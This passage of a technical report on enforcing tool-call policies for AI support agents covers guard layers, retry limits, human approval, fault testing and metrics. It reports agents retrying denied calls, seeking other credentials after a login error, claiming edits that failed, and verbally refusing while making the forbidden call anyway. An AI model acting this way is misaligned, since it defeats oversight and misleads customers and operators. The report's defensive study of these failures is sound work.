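The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without a guard and none with LEANGUARD. The zero is guaranteed, because LEANGUARD's own rules define which calls are forbidden. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of those with feedback and 9.7% of the unguarded ones. Some of the flagged runs with feedback broke requirements that nobody had turned into rules, and in others the judge lacked facts that LEANGUARD had.

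Feedback helped agents recover from denials, raising the share of denied actions that later ran properly from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). Its effect on task completion is less certain, because the difference of two percentage points could be chance (p = 0.13). The largest model completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). But in 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials, the agent with feedback never received a denial, so feedback can't have caused those failures.

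Recovery rates look low partly because many denied calls had no legitimate version. Of 1,613 policy denials, 191 were for actions the agent had already carried out and 153 were for actions the policy ruled out altogether. Feedback explaining the denial also didn't stop the agent from repeating denied calls. The agent's next attempt was the same call, and was denied again, after 30% of bare denials and 22% of denials with feedback.

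The shop tasks are closest to the retailer's work, and enforcement reduced task completion most there. Completion fell from 73.9% without a guard to 65.3% with a guard that refused actions without giving feedback, and adding feedback recovered less than one percentage point. All the models came from one family and the customers were simulated, so the retailer would have to measure the loss on its own chats.

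Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had no permission to change anything in this test, and they completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD let through no call that changed data. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

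### Repairs that come with a proof

LEANGUARD can also search for a corrected call without using the model. The search tries up to 32 edits of the arguments in order of preference and returns the first one that Lean can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the search can return a call that spends 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

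Sankar and colleagues ran the search on the recorded denials after the experiment ended. The arguments caused 252 of the denials, and the search found a proved repair for 88 of these, in a median of 2 ms. Of the repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

LEANGUARD doesn't yet call the search while an agent is running, so nobody knows how agents would respond to the repairs. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later found the same correction on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent may have found the correction mainly in easier tasks.

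The proof shows that the policy allows the new call in the state where the search found it. Whether the customer wants the call depends on which edits the developers treated as faithful. A customer who asked for €30 on a gift card may object to getting it on a bank card that has since expired. The retailer could put a proved repair in the `allowed` field, where the agent can offer it to the customer, but shouldn't run it silently.

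### Guiding the whole conversation

By the time an action is refused, the agent may already have promised C-17 the money. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses this by steering the agent before it acts. A language model first turns the written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking the order, getting consent and then making the change. Before the agent answers each customer message, another model call, the *verifier*, works out how far each request has got in the graph and tells the agent what the next unmet step requires. Ordinary code stores each request's position and rejects steps that aren't in the graph.

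On τ²-bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over the three domains. Most of the gain came from the phone company tasks, where the troubleshooting manual prescribes long sequences of steps and the share rose from 19% to 61%. In the shop tasks, it rose only from 60% to 61%, which could be chance.

Giving the agent the graph isn't enough. Of 40 shop tasks, the agent completed 57.5% in all four attempts without help, 35.0% with the graph in its prompt, and 72.5% with the external verifier. The verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation and made conversations more than five times as long. In the shop, they went from about 35 seconds to 194 seconds.

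PolicyGuide can't replace a deterministic layer. A model judges whether each step is complete, and if the verifier fails, the agent carries on. PolicyGuide also stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate repeat of the stopped call in 13 test cases, all 13 went through. The retailer could use such a guide to prevent premature promises and keep using `decide` to check every call. But its agent has only two tools and its chats are short, so the gain may be too small to justify the cost and delay.

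### False reports and other routes

*HINTBench* (2026) treats a forbidden attempt and a false report about it as separate faults. An agent commits the first if it tries to edit a title without permission, and the second if it receives the error and tells the user that it has changed the title. Blocking the edit doesn't prevent the false report. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports (679) concerned agents that misstated what they had done. People who post about failures aren't a random sample of users, so this figure doesn't show how often agents misstate their actions.

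Customers who press for good news can make false reports more likely. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) therefore tests how agents report a denied permission both when requests are neutral and when users demand an answer or want the failure concealed. The retailer can have the host print the status of each refund under the agent's message, such as "Refund of €180 on O-530: not made." The host takes this status directly from the layer, so the customer sees it whatever the model writes.

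An agent may also try to get around a refusal, as the OpenAI agent did at the Australian government portal. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent whose request is blocked must not quietly look for another route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes milder cases from the company's records, including an agent that got a login error and began looking for other credentials.

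Both companies tell their coding agents not to work around a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. OpenAI claims that in its internal use, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. This is a good reason not to end a session at the first refusal, but the instruction not to work around a denial is only text in a prompt, and the agent may not follow it.

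The retailer can add a firmer limit by making one refusal cover every call with the same effect. If it introduces `issue_credit`, which pays store credit, an agent that can't refund €180 to a card might try €180 in credit. The layer should record the refusal against "money to C-17 for O-530", whichever tool the agent uses, and count both kinds of payment towards the same €100. The permitted offer of €100 stays open. This is feasible for a handful of tools, but not for a coding agent with a command line, because nobody can list all the ways to produce a given effect.

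### Limits on retries

Some agents will keep trying after a refusal, as one did in the airline task described in the next section. Anthropic stops the agent and asks the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the program if no user is present. OpenAI interrupts the current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. In both products, a model decides which actions to deny, and a simple counter enforces the limit on denials.

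Both counts are necessary because any call that isn't denied resets OpenAI's count of consecutive denials. An agent that alternates between forbidden and harmless calls never reaches three in a row, but it reaches ten denials after 19 reviews.

A support chat involves far fewer calls than a coding session, so the retailer can set lower limits:

```
if cause == "authority":              # outages don't count
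    customer.in_a_row += 1
    customer.today += 1
if customer.in_a_row >= 3 or customer.today >= 6:
    disable_tools(session)            # the agent can still talk
    open_staff_case(session)
```

An approved call sets `in_a_row` back to zero. The counts are per customer rather than per chat, so C-17 can't get three more attempts by opening a new chat. Refusals during an outage don't count because the agent did nothing wrong. Once the limit is reached, the host should add its own fixed message that staff will take over, in case the agent promises something else.

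### Asking a person, with a time limit

For the €180 refund, the layer can send the request to a member of staff and give the agent an interim answer. If nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes, the layer should refuse the refund. Otherwise, a customer who asked at three in the morning could get a refund that no one had approved.

The layer has to close the request and record the expiry in one indivisible step. Otherwise, someone who clicks "approve" a second too late could release a refund that the agent has just reported as refused. The layer should also tell the agent whether a reviewer refused the request or nobody answered in time. OpenAI reports review timeouts separately from denials and tells its agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. The retailer's agent can tell C-17 that nobody was available and that staff will reply by email. Staff can still pay the refund the next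 morning through the dashboard, and the agent's expired request can't trigger a second payment.

An approval should cover a single payment of exactly €180 on order O-530, and the layer should check the order's totals again before paying. Similarly, OpenAI's override lets the user approve one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval requests, and warns that they stop paying attention. If the retailer sent 1% of its 20,000 daily chats to staff and each took five minutes, the reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, giving staff a strong incentive to rush. The retailer should send only cases where a person can find out something that the program can't, such as whether the coffee machine is broken. The screen should show staff the amount, the order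 and earlier refunds from the retailer's own tables, not the agent's argument for paying, which could sway them. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its model reviewer for the same reason.

### When half the task has run

Suppose the retailer has added `send_email`. The layer pays C-17 €40 for the kettle and stores the outcome record. Then both audit stores fail, and the layer suppresses the confirming email.

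The refusal must mention the refund: "The refund of €40 on O-481 succeeded earlier. Do not repeat it. Only the email did not run." Without this, the model may treat the whole task as failed and start again once the store recovers. The layer would then pay the refund twice, because two refunds of €40 are still below the €100 cap.

Checking all steps beforehand can prevent some half-finished tasks. Before the payment, the layer could run `decide` on both calls and store both intent records. If C-17 has no email address on file, the agent finds out before any money moves. An outage after the payment no longer blocks the email either, because its intent record is already in durable storage. The method fails when conditions change between the check and the action, or when the email service breaks down. It also requires the agent to know all its steps in advance, but most agents choose each step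 after reading the result of the previous one.

Compensating actions, the basis of the sagas mentioned earlier, undo the completed steps instead. They suit steps that nobody outside the system has noticed. If the agent reserves a replacement machine and the layer then refuses the rest of the exchange, releasing the reservation restores the original state. In the kettle example, compensation would mean charging C-17 €40 because an email failed, which is worse than leaving the email unsent. The charge would also need an audit record, so the outage that blocked the email would block the charge too. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

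In this case it is better to finish the task late than to undo it. When the store recovers, the reconciliation program can find successful refunds without a confirmation and email each customer the amount and date from the outcome record. These emails don't need a model to write them, so the retailer could stop using the agent for confirmation emails.

Handing the case to a person works for combinations nobody foresaw, but it fails if the case never arrives or arrives without its history. Of the 18 phone-company runs that failed under PolicyGuide, 10 ended in a transfer to staff although the agent could still have solved the problem. In the other 8, the agent wrote that a transfer was necessary but never made the tool call to start it. The layer should therefore open the staff case itself and list what ran, what didn't, what remains unknown and what the agent told the customer. If the audit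 store is down, the layer needs another way to deliver the case, such as the text messages that already report the outage.

LEANGUARD's policy for the attack tests blocks further tool calls while an earlier one remains unresolved. Staff who take over a case in which a payment's outcome is unknown should also hold further calls until that payment is resolved, even if C-17 is still in the chat and insists that no money has arrived.

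## Testing the layer and measuring its effects

The retailer's code is meant to stop a refund when the disk is full and block a call when a check crashes. These faults are rare, so a mistake in the code that handles them can go unnoticed through months of normal service. The retailer therefore has to cause each fault deliberately, on a copy of the system connected to the payment provider's test service.

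### Causing the faults

Except in the last row, the test call is C-17's €40 refund for the kettle.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file missing | Rename the file and restart the gateway | The layer blocks every call, permitted ones included, and alerts staff |
| Check crashes | Make the order table return an error | The layer blocks the refund and records why |
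| Check hangs | Delay the order table's answer beyond the time limit | The layer blocks the refund at the limit, and a late "allow" changes nothing |
| Log full | Fill the main disk, then the backup too | With one disk full, the refund runs once the backup has the intent record. With both full, the layer suppresses it and staff get a text message |
| Log slow | Delay both stores by three seconds, then by eight | After three seconds, the layer runs `decide` again and pays. With the longer delay, it refuses after five seconds and never pays |
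| Log confirms but loses the record | Replace the main store with a program that confirms every write and discards it | The refund runs. The next test call raises an alarm, and the nightly comparison lists a payment without a record |
| Crash between intent and outcome | Kill the gateway just after the provider accepts the payment | After the restart, there is one payment, and reconciliation has added its outcome record |
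| Corrected call still out of scope | Request C-18's orders since 2019 in C-17's chat | `narrow` moves the date, `decide` blocks the call, and the database receives no query |

Suppression can't help when a store falsely confirms a write, so that test checks whether the alarms work.

The slow-log test may expose a fault in the retailer's own design. If the log store takes eight seconds to save the intent record, the log contains an approved refund without an outcome, just as it would after a crash. The reconciliation program might then send the request to the provider and pay the refund after the agent has told C-17 it was refused. To prevent this, the layer must save a cancellation under the same key as soon as the log works again, and reconciliation must not resend anything from an outage until it has checked for cancellations. If the gateway crashes before it can save the cancellation,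 a member of staff has to decide.

Each test should compare the provider's list of payments with the audit log and with what the agent told the customer. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* shows why one source alone isn't enough. The study injected ten kinds of fault into an agent system and kept a separate record of what happened at the target. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials. With reconciliation switched off, the system still repeated nothing, so it would have passed a test that only counted payments. But in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

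The test program also has to record evidence that the fault occurred. The same study had to set aside 500 trials on each of its two platforms because it had no direct evidence that a response had been lost or delayed, and it ran a new experiment that recorded such evidence. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a separate record of every fault that occurs. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) counts a timeout or an unexpected crash as inconclusive, never as a prevented attack. At the retailer, a test that ends without a payment does not show that the layer blocked the refund if the model never requested it.

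### Testing each rule

A refund of €400 on C-18's order breaks three rules at once, so the layer would still block it if two of them were missing. Better tests break one condition at a time. All of these take place in C-17's chat:

| Requested refund | Refunds already paid today | Expected verdict | Condition under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 on O-481 | €60 on O-481 | Allow | The order total may reach exactly €100 |
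| €40.01 on O-481 | €60 on O-481 | Block | The order total may not exceed €100 |
| €40 on O-481 | €90 and €50 on other orders | Block | The daily total may not exceed €150 |
| −€100 on O-481 | None | Block | The amount must be positive |
| €40 on O-777 | None | Block | The order must belong to C-17 |

Failing closed can make broken rules look correct. If the order table is down, the layer blocks every refund, so all four tests in which a block is the correct result will pass. The test suite must also include calls that should be permitted, and it must check the recorded reason for each block.

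*Mutation testing* checks whether the tests would fail if a rule were broken. A program makes one small change to the rules, such as deleting `amount > 0`, replacing `<=` with `<`, or changing the final "block" to "allow", and then runs all the tests. If they still pass, either a test is missing or the change doesn't affect any verdict. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) pairs each such change with the smallest case that exposes it and the expected reason for rejection. It doesn't count changes that only corrupt a record's fingerprint, because catching those doesn't test the rules.

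Mutating the written policy that the model reads tests the agent, not the layer. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) does this with airline tasks, for example by deleting the clause on cancellations within 24 hours or changing "cannot" to "can". A programmatic check and a model judge agreed on only 75% of verdicts across 488 of its conversations. The retailer can avoid that uncertainty by comparing the layer's verdicts directly with the expected ones.

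Calls that nearly match a permitted one make especially good tests. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically from the tasks in AgentDojo. In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment to 1,200. Ajar tests whether the defence would also allow other amounts, or a change to a different payment. In a sample of four calls, one with the correct amount and three with wrong amounts, the defence Progent allowed all four, while another, CaMeL, blocked them all. An ordinary attack test would miss Progent's error if the agent never proposed a wrong amount. However, the method depends on accurate labels, and AgentDojo's own checks could confirm only 27% of the 10,471 tests.

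Some violations appear only over several calls. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, describe an agent whose user authorised it only to find a free slot in a calendar, but which also searches related emails and sends a message. Their method missed none of the 1,008 constructed sequences that a defence should have blocked, while the best simpler method missed 509. On plans that language models wrote without knowing the rules, their method caught 92.8%, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. The drop from a perfect score is a good reason to include test sequences that the rule writers didn't invent. For the retailer, these might include two refunds of €75 on one order or a request for store credit after a refused refund.

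### Dry runs on real traffic

In a *dry run*, the layer checks real calls against a new rule and logs the results, while the old rules still determine which calls run. Suppose the retailer wants to lower the refund limit from €100 to €80. After a two-week dry run, staff can read the calls for which the old and new rules gave different results and see which customers the change would affect.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, provide evidence that silent monitoring does not change an agent's behaviour. They ran six models with no monitoring, with silent monitoring and with enforcement. Silent monitoring changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. This is expected because the model receives exactly the same text with or without silent monitoring.

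For the same reason, a dry run can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal. It can also miscount later calls. If C-17 receives a €90 refund that the new rule would have blocked, that €90 still counts towards the daily limit of €150. A later request for €70 then appears to exceed the limit, although it would have passed if the layer had been enforcing the new rule. The dry run should therefore keep its own totals, counting only the refunds that the new rule would have allowed.

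After the dry run, the retailer can enforce the rule in a random 5% of chats, about 1,000 a day, and compare them with the rest. It should limit this test to changes that make the rules stricter or that it would accept for everyone, because a faulty new permission can cause harm in the first chat that uses it.

### Four measures

```
false-block rate   = permitted calls stopped / all permitted calls
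miss rate          = forbidden calls let through / all forbidden calls
truthful narrowing = narrowed answers reported truthfully / all narrowed answers
record coverage    = effects with a matching record / all effects
```

Suppose that in one day the agent makes 39,600 permitted calls and 400 forbidden ones, and the layer blocks 99 of the permitted calls and 392 of the forbidden ones. The false-block rate is 99 / 39,600, or 0.25%, and the miss rate is 8 / 400, or 2%. About a fifth of the refusals (99 of 491) were wrong. Customers and staff who deal with refusals will notice this error rate more than the 0.25%, so the retailer should report both.

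People have to decide from the written policy which calls were forbidden. If the layer's own rules supply the labels, the miss rate is zero by definition, as it was for LEANGUARD. A random sample of 1,000 calls would contain only about ten forbidden ones, so the retailer also needs constructed tests. When a layer misses none of *n* independent tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Repeats of the same attack don't count as independent tests. To support a claim of "below 1%", the retailer would need 300 independent tests with no misses, far more than AEGIS's 48 attacks.

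A simple miss rate also counts every miss equally, however harmful it is. Sharma and colleagues give each forbidden call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effect can be undone and whether it reaches other people or their money. They then divide the total weight of the forbidden calls let through by the total weight of all forbidden calls. Their lowest weight is for reads that affect only the user. It wouldn't suit `find_orders("C-18", ...)` in C-17's chat, because that call discloses another customer's orders and nobody can undo the disclosure. The retailer should give it the same weight as a wrong refund.

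Permitted calls that the layer suppresses during an outage need a separate count. Otherwise they would inflate the false-block rate, which might lead someone to loosen a rule when the real problem is a faulty disk. With a single audit store that works 99.9% of the time, these calls would make up about 0.1% of all calls.

To measure truthful narrowing, staff compare the agent's message with the complete order table. A message passes if the missing orders don't disprove any claim in it. "You've spent €610 since 7 October 2025" passes, while "You've spent €610 in total" fails. If 188 of 200 sampled answers pass, the rate is 94%, and staff can use the other 12 to find where the host should print the coverage date itself.

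The miss rate covers only calls that reach the gateway. Refunds that bypass the gateway lower the record coverage, which the retailer can calculate from its nightly comparison with the provider's list. If the provider lists 600 refunds and 597 have matching records, coverage is 99.5%, and someone has to explain why the other three have no matching record.

A record should count only if it is complete. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports any missing field as missing instead of guessing its value from an error code.

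A layer that blocked everything would have no misses and no unrecorded effects, so these measures mean little without the false-block rate and the share of customers whose problem the agent solved.

### What four checks changed on the airline tasks

*Reason Less, Verify More* provides the most detailed evidence on that last figure, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so `cancel_reservation` cancels a booking even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failed runs with gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

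The researchers added four deterministic checks, which read the database before each change and either allow it or reject it with a reason. They block cancellations the policy forbids, incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hasn't read. The study ran 50 tasks several times each:

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without checks | Success with checks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
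|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The experiment in the second row makes it unlikely that the gain for gpt-4o-mini was luck, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that the checks would help with new ones. Nobody has repeated the gpt-5.2 experiment, and its interval almost reaches zero. The checks also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

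A check can only help where it blocks something, or *fires*. The study therefore approximates the overall gain as the share of tasks with a firing check, multiplied by the gain on those tasks. For gpt-4o-mini, checks fired in 26 of the 50 tasks, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 19.2 points before rounding:

```
tasks where a check fired:   26/50 × 19.2 = 10.0 points
tasks where none fired:      24/50 ×  5.0 =  2.4 points
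overall gain:                               12.4 points
```

The formula keeps only the first line. The 2.4 points in the second line may be chance, since a check that never fires leaves the run unchanged. They may also arise because the researchers sorted the tasks using the runs with checks, which made a task more likely to land in the group where no check fired if the agent happened to avoid violations. For gpt-5.2, the corresponding sum is 18/50 × 33.3 − 32/50 × 2.5, or 12.0 − 1.6 = 10.4 points.

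The retailer can use the formula to predict its own gain. If a dry run shows that the checks would fire in 1% of chats, a gain of 33 points in those chats would raise overall success by only a third of a point. The gain depends just as much on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks selected for this kind of failure, the study's gain was 30 points.

The researchers also examined every block made by any of five candidate checks, the four above and one for basic economy tickets. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not make the blocked call.

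| Check | Right blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 of 161 | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 70 of 90 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 2 of 42 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 15 of 18 | +6 points |
| Passenger number | 9 of 9 | +4 points |

The baggage check shows that a deterministic rule can be consistently wrong, which a combined figure for all five checks would have hidden. The researchers conclude that the cancellation check produced almost all of the 12-point gain. It was the only check whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only 2 points, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. Removing the passenger check raised success by 4 points, even though all nine of its blocks were correct. That could be chance, or a correct block may have left the agent unable to finish the task.

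The study documents one clear example of an agent getting stuck. In task 39, the agent kept running into the same check instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five attempts. In task 48, by contrast, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation, and agents with checks succeeded in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. The check read the booking from the database, so the false information did not affect its result.

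τ²-bench's shop tools already enforce many of their own rules and return an error when a call breaks one. On eight shop tasks, success went from 40 of 64 runs without extra checks to 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. A coding mistake in the checks, which blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted, explains most of the decline. If the retailer's payment service already refuses to refund more than an order cost, a second check for that would probably add little to task success. It could still protect the retailer if the service's own check broke.

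The study's checks fail open, so the results don't show how many legitimate actions a fail-closed system would block. They also don't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation that came with it.

### Refusals, calls and harm

Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent followed the rules. In successful shop tasks, Kang and colleagues counted the changes an agent made without first reading a record that the policy required it to read. The agent skipped this step in 47.6% of changes without a guide, and still skipped it in 34.7% with PolicyGuide. The final database was correct anyway, perhaps because the agent had guessed well.

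A verbal refusal is also weak evidence that a model made no forbidden call. *Mind the GAP* is named after cases in which a model attempts the forbidden call, then refuses the request in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases across the six models even when the prompt told the models to check authorisation first. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which it verbally refused (211 of 266), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but a tester couldn't tell from the conversation transcript alone.

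In that experiment, enforcement reduced the personal data that reached the models' answers by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It didn't detectably reduce the number of forbidden attempts, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. The retailer should therefore expect its agent to keep attempting forbidden actions, however long the rules have been in force.

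*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates three outcomes that many benchmarks combine into one attack success rate: whether the model's answer goes along with the attacker, whether that answer contains evidence of harm, and whether tool calls in a test environment cause actual harm. The benchmark used 12,000 matched pairs of separate runs on the same task, with working tools in only one run of each pair. The runs with tools caused actual harm in 347 cases, and in 291 of these the model's answer in the run without tools had looked safe. Testing without tools would therefore have missed most of the harm, although the 291 cases don't show a model saying one thing and doing another in the same run.

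For the retailer, a single test with a hostile delivery note should record whether the agent agreed to the €400 refund, whether it made the tool call, and whether the provider's test service paid. A well-built layer mainly affects whether the service pays. Tian and colleagues compared prompts, not policy layers, so we can't tell from their results how much a layer would reduce the harm.

### Silent failures in a running system

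Benchmarks last minutes or hours, while a support agent runs for months. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In each case, the automated indicators showed no problem for between 13 hours and 60 days while the system was failing. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 automated checks of its rules and configuration, yet a person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures.

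Sixty-seven of the checks were themselves broken because their code was stored under a field name that the checking program didn't read. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code instead and reported success. Wu found the fault after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which raised no alarm. In another incident, an automatic edit left eight scripts without a line they needed. Their new validation step crashed every time, but a guard that failed open skipped the step and hid the error.

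Wu also found that the automated checks had fully caught none of the first 15 incidents in advance, though checks added afterwards would have blocked repeats of 13 of them. Tests written after an incident protect mainly against that same incident, so the retailer also needs people to regularly read complete chats and compare them with the orders and payments.

The study covers one system with one human operator, and an AI model helped to run the system and write the paper. It includes only failures that the tests missed and someone later found, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about agents in general. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found the problem in other systems too, confirming 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks.

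### What remains untested

No published study appears to have measured how an agent's work and its customers are affected when a layer blocks permitted actions during a logging outage. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* comes closest. When the researchers made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved because the system refused to mark them complete without evidence. But the system wrote that evidence after each action, so the actions had already taken effect. The full system completed about a seventh as many actions per second as one without safeguards, although failing closed on missing authority alone caused no measurable slowdown.

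*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a layer for coding agents that blocks an operation if it can't add the authorisation record. The tests didn't force each record to disk, so the measurements don't include the time spent waiting for a record to be stored durably.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea for software updates in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*. When an update fails partway, their system restores the old version before it records the result. The record matched the running version in all 600 trials, compared with 200 of 600 for a system that let half-finished updates run. Restoring an old version can't undo a payment, however. The guarantee that the record matches the running version also doesn't cover a crash of the whole program during the restoration.

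Several other parts of the retailer's design rest more on argument than on measurement. We don't know how often agents pass on the notice attached to a narrowed answer, or whether they behave better when a refusal distinguishes an outage from a lack of authority. The number of legitimate actions blocked when checks fail closed probably varies too much between systems for a published figure to help.

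The retailer could measure the effect of suppression by running 600 simulated chats about permitted refunds: 200 with a working log, 200 with a broken log and suppression, and 200 with a broken log and refunds that continue unrecorded. For each group, it would count repeated requests, false statements to customers, cases that reached staff, and payments without a record. The results would be only a rough guide to the effect on real customers, because simulated customers don't get angry or leave as real ones do.

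### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer who has to approve the retailer's agent, such as an auditor or a security officer, should ask for the following:

1. **Proof that the layer is the only route.** Someone tries to call the payment service and the database directly from the agent's machine while the reviewer watches, and both refuse.
2. **The results of every fault test,** run on the release that will go live, with evidence that each fault occurred and what the payment provider's list showed afterwards.
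3. **The rule changes that the tests failed to catch,** with an explanation for each. A bare percentage could hide the fact that nobody tests the daily limit.
4. **All four measures as counts, not only percentages,** broken down by rule, with the name of whoever labelled the calls. A rule that is right in 2 of 42 blocks should not go live.
5. **The calls from the dry run on which staff and the rules disagreed,** including those that the retailer decided to accept.
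6. **A rehearsed logging outage.** The report should show how many calls the layer suppressed, what the agent told customers, how long the alarm took, and how staff settled any refund with an unknown outcome.
7. **A trace in both directions.** The reviewer picks ten refunds from the provider's list and asks for their records, then picks ten records and asks for the payments. Staff who didn't build the system should be able to do this.
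8. **A written list of changes that require new tests,** with a person responsible for it. The list should include a new model, because *Reason Less, Verify More* found that checks chosen for gpt-4o-mini made gpt-5.2 do worse on three tasks.

If the retailer can't yet provide some of this evidence, the reviewer can approve a smaller deployment. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours and the returns policy doesn't need customer data or the ability to make payments, so it can run while the retailer finishes testing refunds.
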